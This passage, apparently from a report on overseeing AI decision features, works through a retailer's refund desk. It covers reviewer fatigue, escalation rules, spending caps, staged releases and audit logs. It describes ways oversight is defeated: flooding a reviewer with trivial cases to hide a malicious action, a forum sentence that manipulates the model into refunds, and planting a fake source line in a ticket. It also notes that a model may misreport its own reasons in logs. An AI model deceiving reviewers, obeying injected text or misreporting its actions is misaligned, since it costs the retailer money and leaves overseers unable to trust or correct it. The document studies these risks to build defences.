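A laboratory study avoids this difficulty because the researchers planted the errors themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result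 at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Reviewers who feel sure may therefore have missed the error. Time spent was a better sign than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of that difference may be time spent on the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect, they caught only 1 of 11, though this figure comes from just six people and is weak evidence. Still, the retailer could try placing a few deliberately wrong refunds in Alice's queue, with the executor set to refuse them. This might help her stay alert, and the retailer could measure how many errors she catches.

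*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects such lapses to decades of research on automation. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view. People also watch a machine less closely after it has worked well for a long time, and lose some of the skill they would need to correct it. The position paper, which presents no new data, recommends deliberate pauses at important points, training in recognizing fatigue, and rotating reviewers between tasks. To reduce anchoring, the retailer could show Alice the photo and the order first and reveal the proposed refund only after she has entered her own answer. That would take more time per case, so she could review fewer cases.

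Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that fewer prompts led to worse decisions in an experiment with 113 people who weren't software professionals. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each.

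The group with rules saw fewer prompts than the other group (an average of 10.9 compared with 18) but let through more of the unwanted actions (about 60% compared with about 40%). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had approved 133 at the prompt.

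Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute approval fatigue. Yan also compared whole designs that differed in more than the number of prompts, so we can't isolate what made people approve more. But the experiment suggests that interrupting reviewers less often isn't enough to make them careful.

Better approval prompts may help more. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes and shows the user which files would change, instead of asking her to approve each command. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, and users had to respond less often. Alice's screen could show "pay $240 to the original card, third refund in 90 days" next to the photo, instead of the name of a tool and an order number.

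### When more review catches less

If a reviewer's attention runs out, sending her more cases could let more errors through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines this with a simulation of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model together gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

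The reviewer in the simulation is perfect until she reaches her capacity, *C*, and then gets worse with every case:

reliability at case *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action among her first 25 cases. By the 50th case she has a 50% chance of catching one, and from the 65th onward the chance stays at 20%. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that went through, either because nobody reviewed them or because the reviewer was too tired:

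| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, reviewing every action is worse than reviewing about two-thirds of them. The remaining third has the lowest risk scores. Few of these actions are dangerous, but reviewing them tires the reviewer before she reaches some dangerous ones.

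The best share to review is 64 percent of the 125 actions, or 80, even though the reviewer in the first row is fully reliable for only ten. Reviewing more than she can reliably handle still helps because an unreviewed action always goes through, while even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five. The model is therefore a poor argument for cutting review down to what people can do comfortably.

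Turan says that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. That is generous, since participants in the laboratory study of programmers missed most of the hidden defects in tasks lasting only a few minutes. The simulation shows that more review can be less safe, but a company would have to measure its own reviewers to learn when additional review starts to reduce safety.

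### Six hundred cases a day

Suppose the retailer escalates every refund and every account lock. Alice then receives 600 cases a day, of which 12 are wrong (ten refunds and two locks). In an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each case. Assume that with 360 cases, and so 80 seconds for each, she would catch 90% of the errors she sees, and that above 360 cases her catch rate falls in proportion to the time she has per case. At 600 cases, her catch rate is then 90% × 360/600 = 54%.

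| What Alice reads | Errors in those cases | Share she catches | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 cases | 12 | 54% | 6.5 |
| 360 random cases | 7.2 | 90% | 6.5 |
| 360 well-chosen cases | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The entire gain of about 2.5 more errors caught a day comes from choosing the right cases. Giving Alice fewer cases doesn't help by itself here, because although she reads a random 360 more carefully, nobody reads the other 240, which hold 4.8 errors on average. If the retailer added the remaining 240 to the chosen 360, she would catch 6.5 errors instead of 9, the same effect as in Turan's simulation.

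The selection doesn't have to be very accurate. Alice could read all 100 locks, including the two that are wrong, and 260 refunds that contain eight of the ten wrong ones. The refunds she reads would need an error rate of about 3.1%, compared with 0.8% among the 240 she skips. But a bad selection is worse than none. If the 360 items she chose held only six errors, she would catch 5.4, fewer than if she hurried through everything.

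The 90% figure is invented and may be optimistic. If Alice caught only 39% of the errors in her chosen cases, as the programmers did with hidden defects, she would find about four a day.

### Choosing the cases

For each proposal, the retailer can compare what a review is likely to save with what it costs. A review is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* × *q* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* is the cost of the review. Reversibility enters through *L*, which should include only the loss that remains after the retailer has undone what it can.

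If Alice costs the retailer $27 an hour, an 80-second review costs 60 cents. With a 2% chance of error and a 90% chance of catching it, the rule gives these results:

| Proposal | Loss if wrong | Expected saving from a review | Worth 60 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a ticket's label | $1 | $0.02 | No |
| Refund $20 | $20 | $0.36 | No |
| Refund $60 | $60 | $1.08 | Yes |
| Lock an account | $200 | $3.60 | Yes |

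The $200 is a judgment about how bad it is to shut a customer out, and no formula can supply it. Reasonable people may also disagree about which actions are risky at all. Turan had one or more language models play three reviewers and classify 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The most permissive reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were models, the figure doesn't establish how much people would disagree. The retailer can find out by giving the same 50 cases to three employees.

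The relative size of the losses assigned to each error can determine the whole policy. Turan set the loss from letting a forbidden action run at 50 and the loss from an unnecessary review at 1. With those values, an action should be escalated if there is more than a 2% chance that it is forbidden. Escalating almost everything therefore minimized the loss before reviewer fatigue was taken into account.

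At the retailer, the rule would also send Alice more refunds than she can read, because it values her time only at her wage. Once her day is full, adding a case costs the retailer the loss she would have prevented in the case it displaces. So the retailer should rank the cases by *p* × *L* × *q*, give her the top 360, and hire a second reviewer if the cases just below the cutoff would save more than they cost to review.

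Ranking works only if *p* differs between cases. The retailer can estimate *p* from its own history. If audits show that 6% of proposed refunds for missing parcels are wrong, but only 1% of those for cracked kettles, reviewers should check the missing-parcel refunds first. The model can also estimate *p* by attaching a percentage to each proposal.

Such percentages are useful for the cost rule only if they are calibrated, so that proposals the model rates as 99% certain are right 99% of the time. Suppose an audit of 1,000 such refunds finds 30 errors instead of ten. Reviewing a $60 refund would save 54 cents at the stated 1% chance of error, which would not be worth it, but $1.62 at the measured 3%. Calibration matters less for choosing the top 360, because the percentages only need to put the cases in roughly the right order.

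The available results give little reason to trust either without a test. Turan examined how well the risk scores separated safe actions from dangerous ones, but didn't measure calibration. To catch every dangerous action, the system had to escalate nearly every safe one too. A stronger model did only slightly better. The actions were deliberately difficult, so ordinary refunds may be easier to sort.

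Hand-written definitions of "low risk" can fail too. In their replay of old decisions, Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a rule that let short translations skip review if they came from a low-risk subject area and passed checks of terminology and structure. Human editors had changed about 63% of the additional translations that skipped review under this rule. Many of those changes may have been stylistic, and an edit doesn't prove that the translation was wrong. But a company that considered these translations low-risk because they passed its automatic checks would have misjudged what its reviewers contributed.

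An attacker can also exploit the way a company chooses which cases people review. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions. At the support desk, a fraudster could open hundreds of trivial tickets before submitting the false claim. It helps to rank cases by expected loss, which puts trivial tickets at the bottom, and to limit how many cases one customer can place in the queue.

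The fraudster could instead make the claim look ordinary, with a common product and a price just below those Alice usually reviews. To guard against this, the retailer can fill 20 of her 360 daily places with a random sample of the cases she would otherwise skip. At an error rate of 0.8%, she would find about one wrong refund a week in this sample, if she caught them all. If she starts finding one a day, the retailer is skipping the wrong cases.

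## Limiting how much damage an error can do

Suppose that on a Monday morning Alice finds six wrong refunds in her random sample of 20, when she usually finds about one a week. Something changed over the weekend, and the feature has been paying wrong refunds ever since. Her review comes too late to stop those payments, so the loss depends on the limits the retailer set beforehand.

### Calculating exposure

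Exposure is the most harm that a feature can do before someone or something stops it. If every wrong decision costs about the same, it is the product of four numbers:

exposure = decisions per hour × share wrong × cost of each wrong decision × hours until the feature stops

Customers can ask for refunds at any hour, so this example assumes that the desk's 500 a day arrive evenly, at about 21 an hour. On an ordinary day, 2% of them are wrong at $60 each, so the expected loss is $25 an hour. The exposure is the loss under the worst values that the retailer's limits permit. If every refund is wrong from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning, the retailer loses $1,250 an hour for 62 hours, or $77,500. If a fraudster can also push the rate up to 300 refunds an hour at $100 each, the loss over the same period is $1.86 million. The policy check would allow all of these payments if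 each one looked acceptable by itself.

The number of hours a model runs before it is stopped is often the easiest factor to reduce. Stopping it after half an hour instead of 62 hours cuts the exposure by more than 99%, while making it ten times more accurate can't be done in a week. Some harm continues after the stop, because a locked-out customer stays locked out until someone corrects the decision.

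### Scattered errors and common causes

A 2% error rate doesn't show whether errors are spread out or concentrated in time. If each refund has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the retailer pays an average of ten wrong refunds a day, and between four and 16 on about 96% of days. A feature that is right for 51 weeks and gets every refund wrong in the remaining week has nearly the same yearly error rate, but it costs the retailer $210,000 in that week.

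Errors in the second pattern usually share a cause. Someone may have replaced the 30-day returns policy with last year's 60-day version, so the feature now approves every late return up to day 60. A new model version may interpret "not as described" more generously than the old one. Or a fraudster may have found a sentence that reliably produces refunds and posted it on a forum. Asking a second model to check the first doesn't help if both use the same outdated policy.

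The policy check and Alice's review deal with one case at a time. They can reduce scattered errors, but a cause shared by several errors is easier to detect by looking at many decisions together, for example at their number or total value.

### Refunds triple overnight

Suppose the forum post triples the refunds from 500 to 1,500 a day, still at $60 each and spread evenly over 24 hours. The added 1,000 are all wrong, and for simplicity we assume the usual 500 are correct. The wrong refunds pass the policy check because the customers own the orders and the amounts are below $100.

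| Limit | When it takes effect | Wrongly paid | Valid refunds held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $60,000 | None |
| $36,000 a day | After 9.6 hours | $24,000 | 300 |
| $1,500 an hour, then the feature stops | After 24 minutes | $1,000 | About 21 for each hour it stays off |

Both caps are 20% above normal spending. The daily cap allows 600 refunds, of which 400 are wrong, and holds the other 900. An employee then has to separate the 300 valid claims in that group from the 600 bad ones. At 360 cases a day, that would take Alice two and a half days.

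The hourly cap limits losses better than the daily cap because reaching it stops the feature. If it only paused payments until the next hour, the retailer would pay out $1,500 every hour, $1,000 of it wrongly, and by midnight would have lost $24,000, the same as under the daily cap.

A cap this tight would also stop the feature on ordinary days. If refunds arrive at random at an average of 21 an hour, about 15% of normal hours would exceed the 25 refunds that $1,500 covers, so the feature would stop three or four times a day. Raising the cap to $2,400, or 40 refunds, would reduce false stops to about one every two years. In the surge, the higher cap would stop the feature after 38 minutes, with $1,600 wrongly paid. Avoiding the false stops is worth the extra $600. Real refunds also cluster in the daytime and after holidays, so the retailer should set the cap from its own records, perhaps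 with a higher one for January.

A patient fraudster can stay below both caps. Three extra refunds an hour would bring in $4,320 a day and leave the daily total under $36,000 on most days. Errors can also leave the total unchanged. Suppose the outdated policy leads the feature to pay 100 claims a day that it should refuse and refuse 100 that it should pay. The retailer still pays 500 refunds and $30,000, but $6,000 goes to the wrong people and 100 customers don't get what they are owed. No cap on totals can detect these errors, but checking individual cases can. If a fifth of the paid refunds are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong refund, although the reviewer still has to recognize it. The retailer should sample refusals too, because customers who accept a wrong refusal never appear in the payment records.

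### Other limits and the errors they miss

*Caps per refund and per customer.* The refund rule's $100 limit caps the cost of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. Its limit on repeat refunds stops a customer from collecting refund after refund, unless they open a new account each time.

*Automatic stops on unusual rates.* Software can switch off a language model feature when a rate becomes unusual, such as the share of tickets that end in a refund or the number of account locks per hour. Suppose the model at a retailer's support desk normally locks about four accounts an hour. If an app update makes every phone look like a new device, the model might lock hundreds, and a stop at 15 would prevent most of those locks. A slow change can escape the stop, especially if the software keeps updating its baseline to last week's figures. The stop can also block legitimate work, for example when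 a product recall triples refunds, so somebody has to be available to switch the feature back on. An attacker who knows the threshold could trigger the stop on purpose to slow down the desk.

An alert that doesn't stop the action offers much less protection. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. In 72%, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and usually no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

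*Lists of protected targets.* Some targets are too important for the feature to touch, such as the account that the retailer's own warehouse uses to place orders. Code in front of the executor can keep a list of these targets and refuse any action on them. The list doesn't cover targets that nobody has added yet, which are often new systems. If an intruder takes over a protected account, the list also stops the feature from acting against that account.

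*A manual stop.* An employee needs a button that cuts off the executor's access to the payment system. Telling the model to stop isn't enough, since payments may already be waiting in the executor. The button can limit the damage from problems that no one thought to measure, but only after somebody notices them. In the surge, wrong refunds cost $2,500 an hour. If it takes three hours to notice the problem and find a manager who is allowed to press the button, the loss is $7,500.

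The retailer also has to choose a safe default, which is what happens while the feature is off. Refund requests can wait for an employee, but 500 arrive each day and Alice reads 360, so the backlog grows by 140 a day. Paying all of them automatically would clear the backlog but defeat the purpose of the stop. For accounts that may be hijacked, a fixed rule could block large purchases from new devices until an employee has time to look. A safe default doesn't correct anything the feature did before it stopped, and it may fail if nobody has tried it. The retailer should test it by switching the feature off for an hour on a quiet day.

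### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading relied on automated decisions long before language models, and one failure there shows what happens when limits exist but aren't connected to anything. On August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US stocks, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

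The software split each large order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was installing an update on eight servers, a few at a time over several days, when a technician missed one and no second person checked. The update reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on the old function. That function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. Engineers had moved the code that counted the shares in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders.

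Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither stopped the unwanted orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block new orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions grew evenly, they passed the limit within about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

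Knight's staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because it turned on the old function there as well. The firm had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

A rule against this kind of failure already existed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out what brokers must do before an order reaches the market, along with some checks afterward. Most of it carries over to the support desk:

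| Requirement for brokers | Equivalent for refunds |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset threshold | Caps per customer and on the daily total |
| Reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period | The $100 limit and an hourly cap |
| Reject orders that look like duplicates | Refuse a second full refund on the same order |
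| Block trading in securities that a person may not trade | A list of protected accounts |
| Send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately | A live list of paid refunds |
| Review the controls at least once a year | The same, and after each new model version |

The rule also requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits. For the retailer, that would mean setting the caps in its own software instead of relying on the model's supplier.

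The SEC notes that Knight also lacked a control comparing the orders leaving its software with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, almost any threshold would have caught the error. The retailer could compare refunds paid with refund requests received. This would catch a bug that pays each refund 50 times, even if every proposal was correct. It wouldn't catch the surge from the forum post, because each of those refunds had a matching request.

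Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Its failure came from ordinary code repeating one action exactly, and a language model's errors are usually less uniform. But caps and stops don't depend on why payments are wrong, so the case is a good precedent for the payments a decision feature makes. It is less useful for wrong messages, which have no total to cap.

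### Releasing a new version in stages

Knight installed the software in stages, but this helped little because nobody compared the results from one server with those from another. A staged release works only if someone measures the results of each stage before starting the next.

The first stage is often called shadow mode. The new version receives the same tickets as the current process, and software stores its proposals without passing them to the executor. Nothing takes effect, so the exposure is zero. In the second stage, the new version handles a small random share of real cases, and the retailer increases that share if the results remain good.

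The number of cases needed depends on how small a change the retailer wants to detect. Suppose the current version gets 2% wrong and the retailer wants to know if the new one gets 4% wrong. A standard formula gives the number of cases for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.04. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Each version then needs about 1,140 cases. If the new version handles 10% of refunds, or 50 a day, that takes 23 days. For account locks, 10% is ten a day, so it takes 114 days. An afternoon without problems is therefore very little evidence against a change of this size.

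Large faults show up much sooner. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 20% takes roughly 45 cases, which is less than a day's refunds at the 10% stage. Starting with a small share of refunds mainly limits the losses from such faults. If every refund from the new version is wrong for the first eight hours, the retailer loses $1,000 at a 10% share and $10,000 at full release. The share makes little difference to the cost of the smaller rise, because the extra errors cost about $1,370 over 1,140 refunds, whether the new version handles them in three days at full release or 23 days at a 10% share.

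These figures depend on knowing which refunds were wrong. Checking 1,140 refunds at 80 seconds each takes more than 25 hours. Shadow mode reduces this work because both versions process the same tickets. When they make the same proposal, they are either both right or both wrong, so the auditor can compare their accuracy by checking only the tickets on which they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 1,140 tickets, she checks 57. She would miss errors that both versions make, such as those from an outdated policy, so this method shows whether the new version is worse than the old one but not whether either is good.

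The retailer should also fix the number of cases in advance. If it repeats the test every morning and stops at the first bad result, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%. It can still keep a separate rule for stopping early if there is an obvious disaster.

### One ticket change, many hidden steps

Shadow mode can't show what happens after a proposal takes effect, which for tickets can include many further changes. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. The environment contains over 4,000 business rules, which change data as soon as a condition is met, and 55 workflows, which can run through several steps and systems. A sample log from a single update lists 88 changes in four tables, 78 of them new entries.

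In one example, a user may not hold equipment above his security clearance. An agent assigns him two more devices, both within his clearance. The first gives him more than three devices, which triggers a workflow that lowers his clearance by one level. A second workflow then takes away the devices he is no longer cleared for, but the agent has received only success messages.

Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks in this environment, each taking 13 steps on average. They compared ordinary tool responses with a setting in which the model also received a log of every change in the database:

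| Model | Completed, tool responses | Completed without breaking a constraint | Completed, with change logs | Completed without breaking a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the logs, the models broke a constraint in most of the tasks they completed. The logs helped every model, but even the best one broke a constraint in nearly half of the tasks it completed. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Experts designed the tasks around hidden workflows on one platform, and 2% is a single task. The results show that this kind of failure happens, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen at a given company.

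At the retailer, a wrong label can also set off other programs, such as the one that issues nightly refunds for tickets marked "damaged: yes." Before letting the feature change a field such as "priority," the retailer can change that field on a test copy of the ticket system and list every table that changes. In live use, ordinary code can compare the change log with that list and stop the feature if a label change reaches the payment records. This check doesn't require the model to predict anything, but it needs a detailed log, which Gupta and colleagues note can be slow, expensive or closed to most users. The test can also miss a workflow that runs only at night or only for certain customers.

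### When isolating a machine causes an outage

Security teams face the same problem, but their errors can do more damage. A common response to an intrusion is to isolate a machine, or cut it off from the network, so that the intruder can't move on to others. If the machine is a laptop, one employee loses an afternoon. If it is the company's only DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, programs across the company can no longer find one another. If a feature isolates 200 laptops and one DNS server in a year, isolating the server may do nearly all the damage, so the average damage per decision is misleading. No hourly cap would prevent that one decision, so the server should be on the protected list.

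*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses the DNS server as a hypothetical example of what automated containment must avoid. Its system gives most of the decision to a separately trained program, which examines a map of recent logins and chooses what to investigate. The language model explains the result to an analyst. On its own, the system may take only reversible actions, such as ending a login session, and it must supply a script for undoing each one. Before any containment, it is supposed to try the action on a simulated copy of the network and check for failures that would spread. A kill switch returns the company to simple rule-based logging in under a minute.

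Reconnecting a DNS server or unlocking an account doesn't give back the time people lost. Vallabhaneni and colleagues seem to recognize this, because they list disconnecting a machine among the irreversible actions that need approval. They are less clear about milder containment. In one part of the paper they require a person's click for every change to the infrastructure, but in another they let reversible measures run after a second model has checked the evidence.

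The paper reports results for detection and speed, but none for the simulated trial or the undo scripts. On eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the system's alarms were correct, and it found 87% of the attacks that testers had carried out. Its median time to produce a recommendation was 6.3 seconds. The trained program could choose only among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, so it never isolated anything. If a company did contain a machine after every alarm, about nine in 100 containments would isolate a machine that was not under attack. The simulated copy might prevent some of the resulting outages, but only if it includes the connection that breaks. It could easily lack the connection for a backup that runs once a month.

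In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, from the 2026 NDSS security conference, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu try to choose better actions in the first place. They trained a fairly small model on 68,000 incidents, nearly all synthetic. At each step of a response, the model suggests three actions and simulates how the recovery might continue after each. The software then picks the action with the shortest predicted time until the company has removed the intruder and restored its services.

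The tests used logs from 25 attacks and five false alarms, and measured recovery in actions rather than minutes. Each action counted as one unit, or two if it included unnecessary steps, so isolating a DNS server counted the same as isolating a laptop. The method's average recovery took 13.46 units, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next best model. Without the look-ahead, the average rose to 20.87. About 3% of recoveries failed, roughly the same as for Gemini.

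The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that the chance of choosing a "hallucinated" action can be made very small. It defines such an action as one that brings recovery no closer, which covers useless steps but not outages. Hammar and colleagues point out that a company can include lost service in the calculation, which could change the choice. Suppose isolating a server takes one minute but stops work for two hours, while blocking the intruder's account takes 20 minutes and interrupts nobody. Isolation is the better choice if only the time each action takes is counted, but blocking the account is better once the two hours are added. The researchers didn't test this version, or any version in a working security center, and they still want people to oversee critical decisions.

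The two approaches would work together: the planner could propose actions, and a rule like SENTINEL-RL's could determine which of them run without a person. But neither study measured how much healthy service its system would interrupt. Before connecting either system to real machines, a company can measure part of this disruption by isolating each server in turn on a test network and recording which services fail.

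## Recording how a decision was made

A customer whose refund the retailer has refused may ask what happened to her request, which rule justified the refusal, or what influenced the model. The retailer can tell her what happened if its software stored each step, and which rule applied if it also stored the facts that the policy check used. Neither answer requires anyone to understand the model. What influenced the model is harder to establish, because no stored field contains it. The software can store a reason that the model writes for its proposal, but that reason may not be true.

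The humanities grants case had the same gap. The emails and testimony showed who had chosen the grants, but not how ChatGPT had interpreted "DEI."

### The record of a refused refund

Suppose a customer buys a toaster oven for $85. On September 7 the retailer refunds $30 because the baking tray was missing. On September 14 the oven stops heating, and she asks for her money back. The model proposes a refund of $85, and the policy check refuses it. The decision record could look like this:

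| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Input as the model received it | What did the customer send? | "You refunded $30 for the missing tray, but now the oven won't heat. I want my money back." No photo |
| Retrieved documents, with versions | What else was in the prompt? | Returns policy, version 12. Order record copied on September 5: paid $85, refunded $0 |
| Model, prompt version and settings | Which system produced the proposal? | Model 3.2, prompt 41, standard settings |
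| Proposal | What did the model put forward? | Refund $85, reason "faulty item" |
| Policy result | Which rule applied, and to what facts? | Refund rule, version 4. Payment system lists $85 paid and $30 refunded. Refuse, because $115 exceeds $85 |
| Approver and evidence shown | Who decided, and from what? | Nobody. The rule refused without escalating |
| Action sent | What did the software do? | No payment request. Refusal email, full text stored |
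| Effect confirmed | Did it happen? | Mail server accepted the email at 2:03 p.m. No new refund on the order |

If an employee had decided the case, the sixth row would contain her approval record and what her screen displayed. The last two rows are separate because software can send a request that never takes effect, or lose an approved action without sending it. For a scanned invoice, the input row would need both the original file and the extracted text the model received.

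### Three people use the record

*The customer complains.* An employee can tell her that the oven cost $85, that the retailer had already returned $30, and that its software blocks any refund that would take the total above the price. All of this is true whatever the model's reasons were. The record also shows that $55 of the price has not been refunded. If the model had proposed $55, the rule would have escalated the case, so the employee can now consider refunding that amount. If the customer replies that the $30 never arrived, the employee has to ask the payment provider, because the record shows only that the payment system listed the refund.

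An auditor wants to know whether the feature applied the refund rule correctly. She runs version 4 of the rule on the stored facts and gets the same refusal. She can check every refusal that month this way without running the model. The record doesn't show who approved version 4 or why it replaced version 3, so she needs a separate history of changes for that.

*An engineer looks for similar cases.* She notices that the order record in the prompt was two days older than the $30 refund. She searches for every proposal whose order record was older than the order's latest refund and finds, say, 41 among the month's 15,000. The retailer will need this list if it has to correct them. Searching for the model's reason, "faulty item," would have returned thousands of ordinary claims and missed any lost-parcel claims with the same problem. Her search doesn't establish that the outdated record caused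 this proposal, since the customer's message mentioned the $30.

### The code has to write it

A model could fill in such a record itself, but it may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the surrounding code to write each entry and store it where the agent can't change it. The code should also label text with its actual source and ignore any source named in the text itself. Otherwise a customer could make her ticket look like company policy by writing "Source: returns policy, version 13" in it. They cite a study in which planting one such line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

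Ordinary logs often lack information an investigator needs. In the same study, existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps, so a program that checked the logs for broken rules also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the records they designed on 240 multi-step runs, planting faults in half of them, such as an agent reusing an old approval. Full records showed the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its source lowered the figure for full records to 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia also designed the faults, so faults that nobody anticipated would probably be harder to trace. The comparison still gives a good reason to store document versions and sources as well as the final tool call.

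### What a hash chain proves

Records are useful in a dispute only if nobody can quietly rewrite them. An append-only log, like the ledger of approvals, forbids changes to old entries, and a hash chain makes such changes detectable if someone gets around that restriction. Software computes the hash of each entry from its contents and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means "joined to." Suppose someone changes the record of the earlier toaster oven refund from $30 to $85 to make it look as if the customer got all her money back. The hashes for that entry and every later one no longer match, so that person would have to recompute them all to hide the change.

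Whoever controls the log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs, adds that such a person can delete the latest entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The remedy is to regularly give an outside party the latest hash and the number of entries. As *AuthGuard-R* (2026) explains for robots, the interval determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. If the retailer sends the hash once a day, it could delete up to 2,000 cases unnoticed. If it sends the hash every hour, it could delete up to about 83.

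The outside party should have no stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail, which checks the integrity of cloud logs but requires its users to trust Amazon. A customer suing the retailer likewise has little reason to trust a log that only the retailer controls.

According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a hash can show that a record existed and hasn't changed, but not who wrote it, whether anyone authorized the action, or whether the contents are true. For example, if the payment system lists a $30 refund that never reached the customer, the chain preserves that error.

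The log may also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The paper also gives the example of two retailers with identical logs, one of which has paid a $400 refund without recording it. Both logs pass every check, so the checks can't show which retailer made the payment. A single authentic entry for an unapproved refund can disprove the claim that no refund above $100 goes out without approval, but the log alone can't support that claim. An auditor would also need an independent source that lists any such refund, such as the payment provider's records.

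### Running the decision again

An investigator can replay a decision by reading the stored outputs or by running the software again. The stored proposal and email do not change. Rerunning the policy check also gives the same result, provided the retailer has kept version 4 and the facts the check used.

The model may not repeat its decision, because software usually picks each piece of its text partly at random. The supplier may also have changed or withdrawn the model since September. Even an exact copy of the request may not reproduce the decision, because servers often keep intermediate results from text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which stored results from an abandoned step changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text wasn't in the new request. Clearing and rebuilding the stored results fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia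 expect the problem mainly in long sessions that the server keeps open, so a desk that starts a new session for each ticket should be less exposed. The retailer can record the server's session number, or note that its supplier doesn't disclose one.

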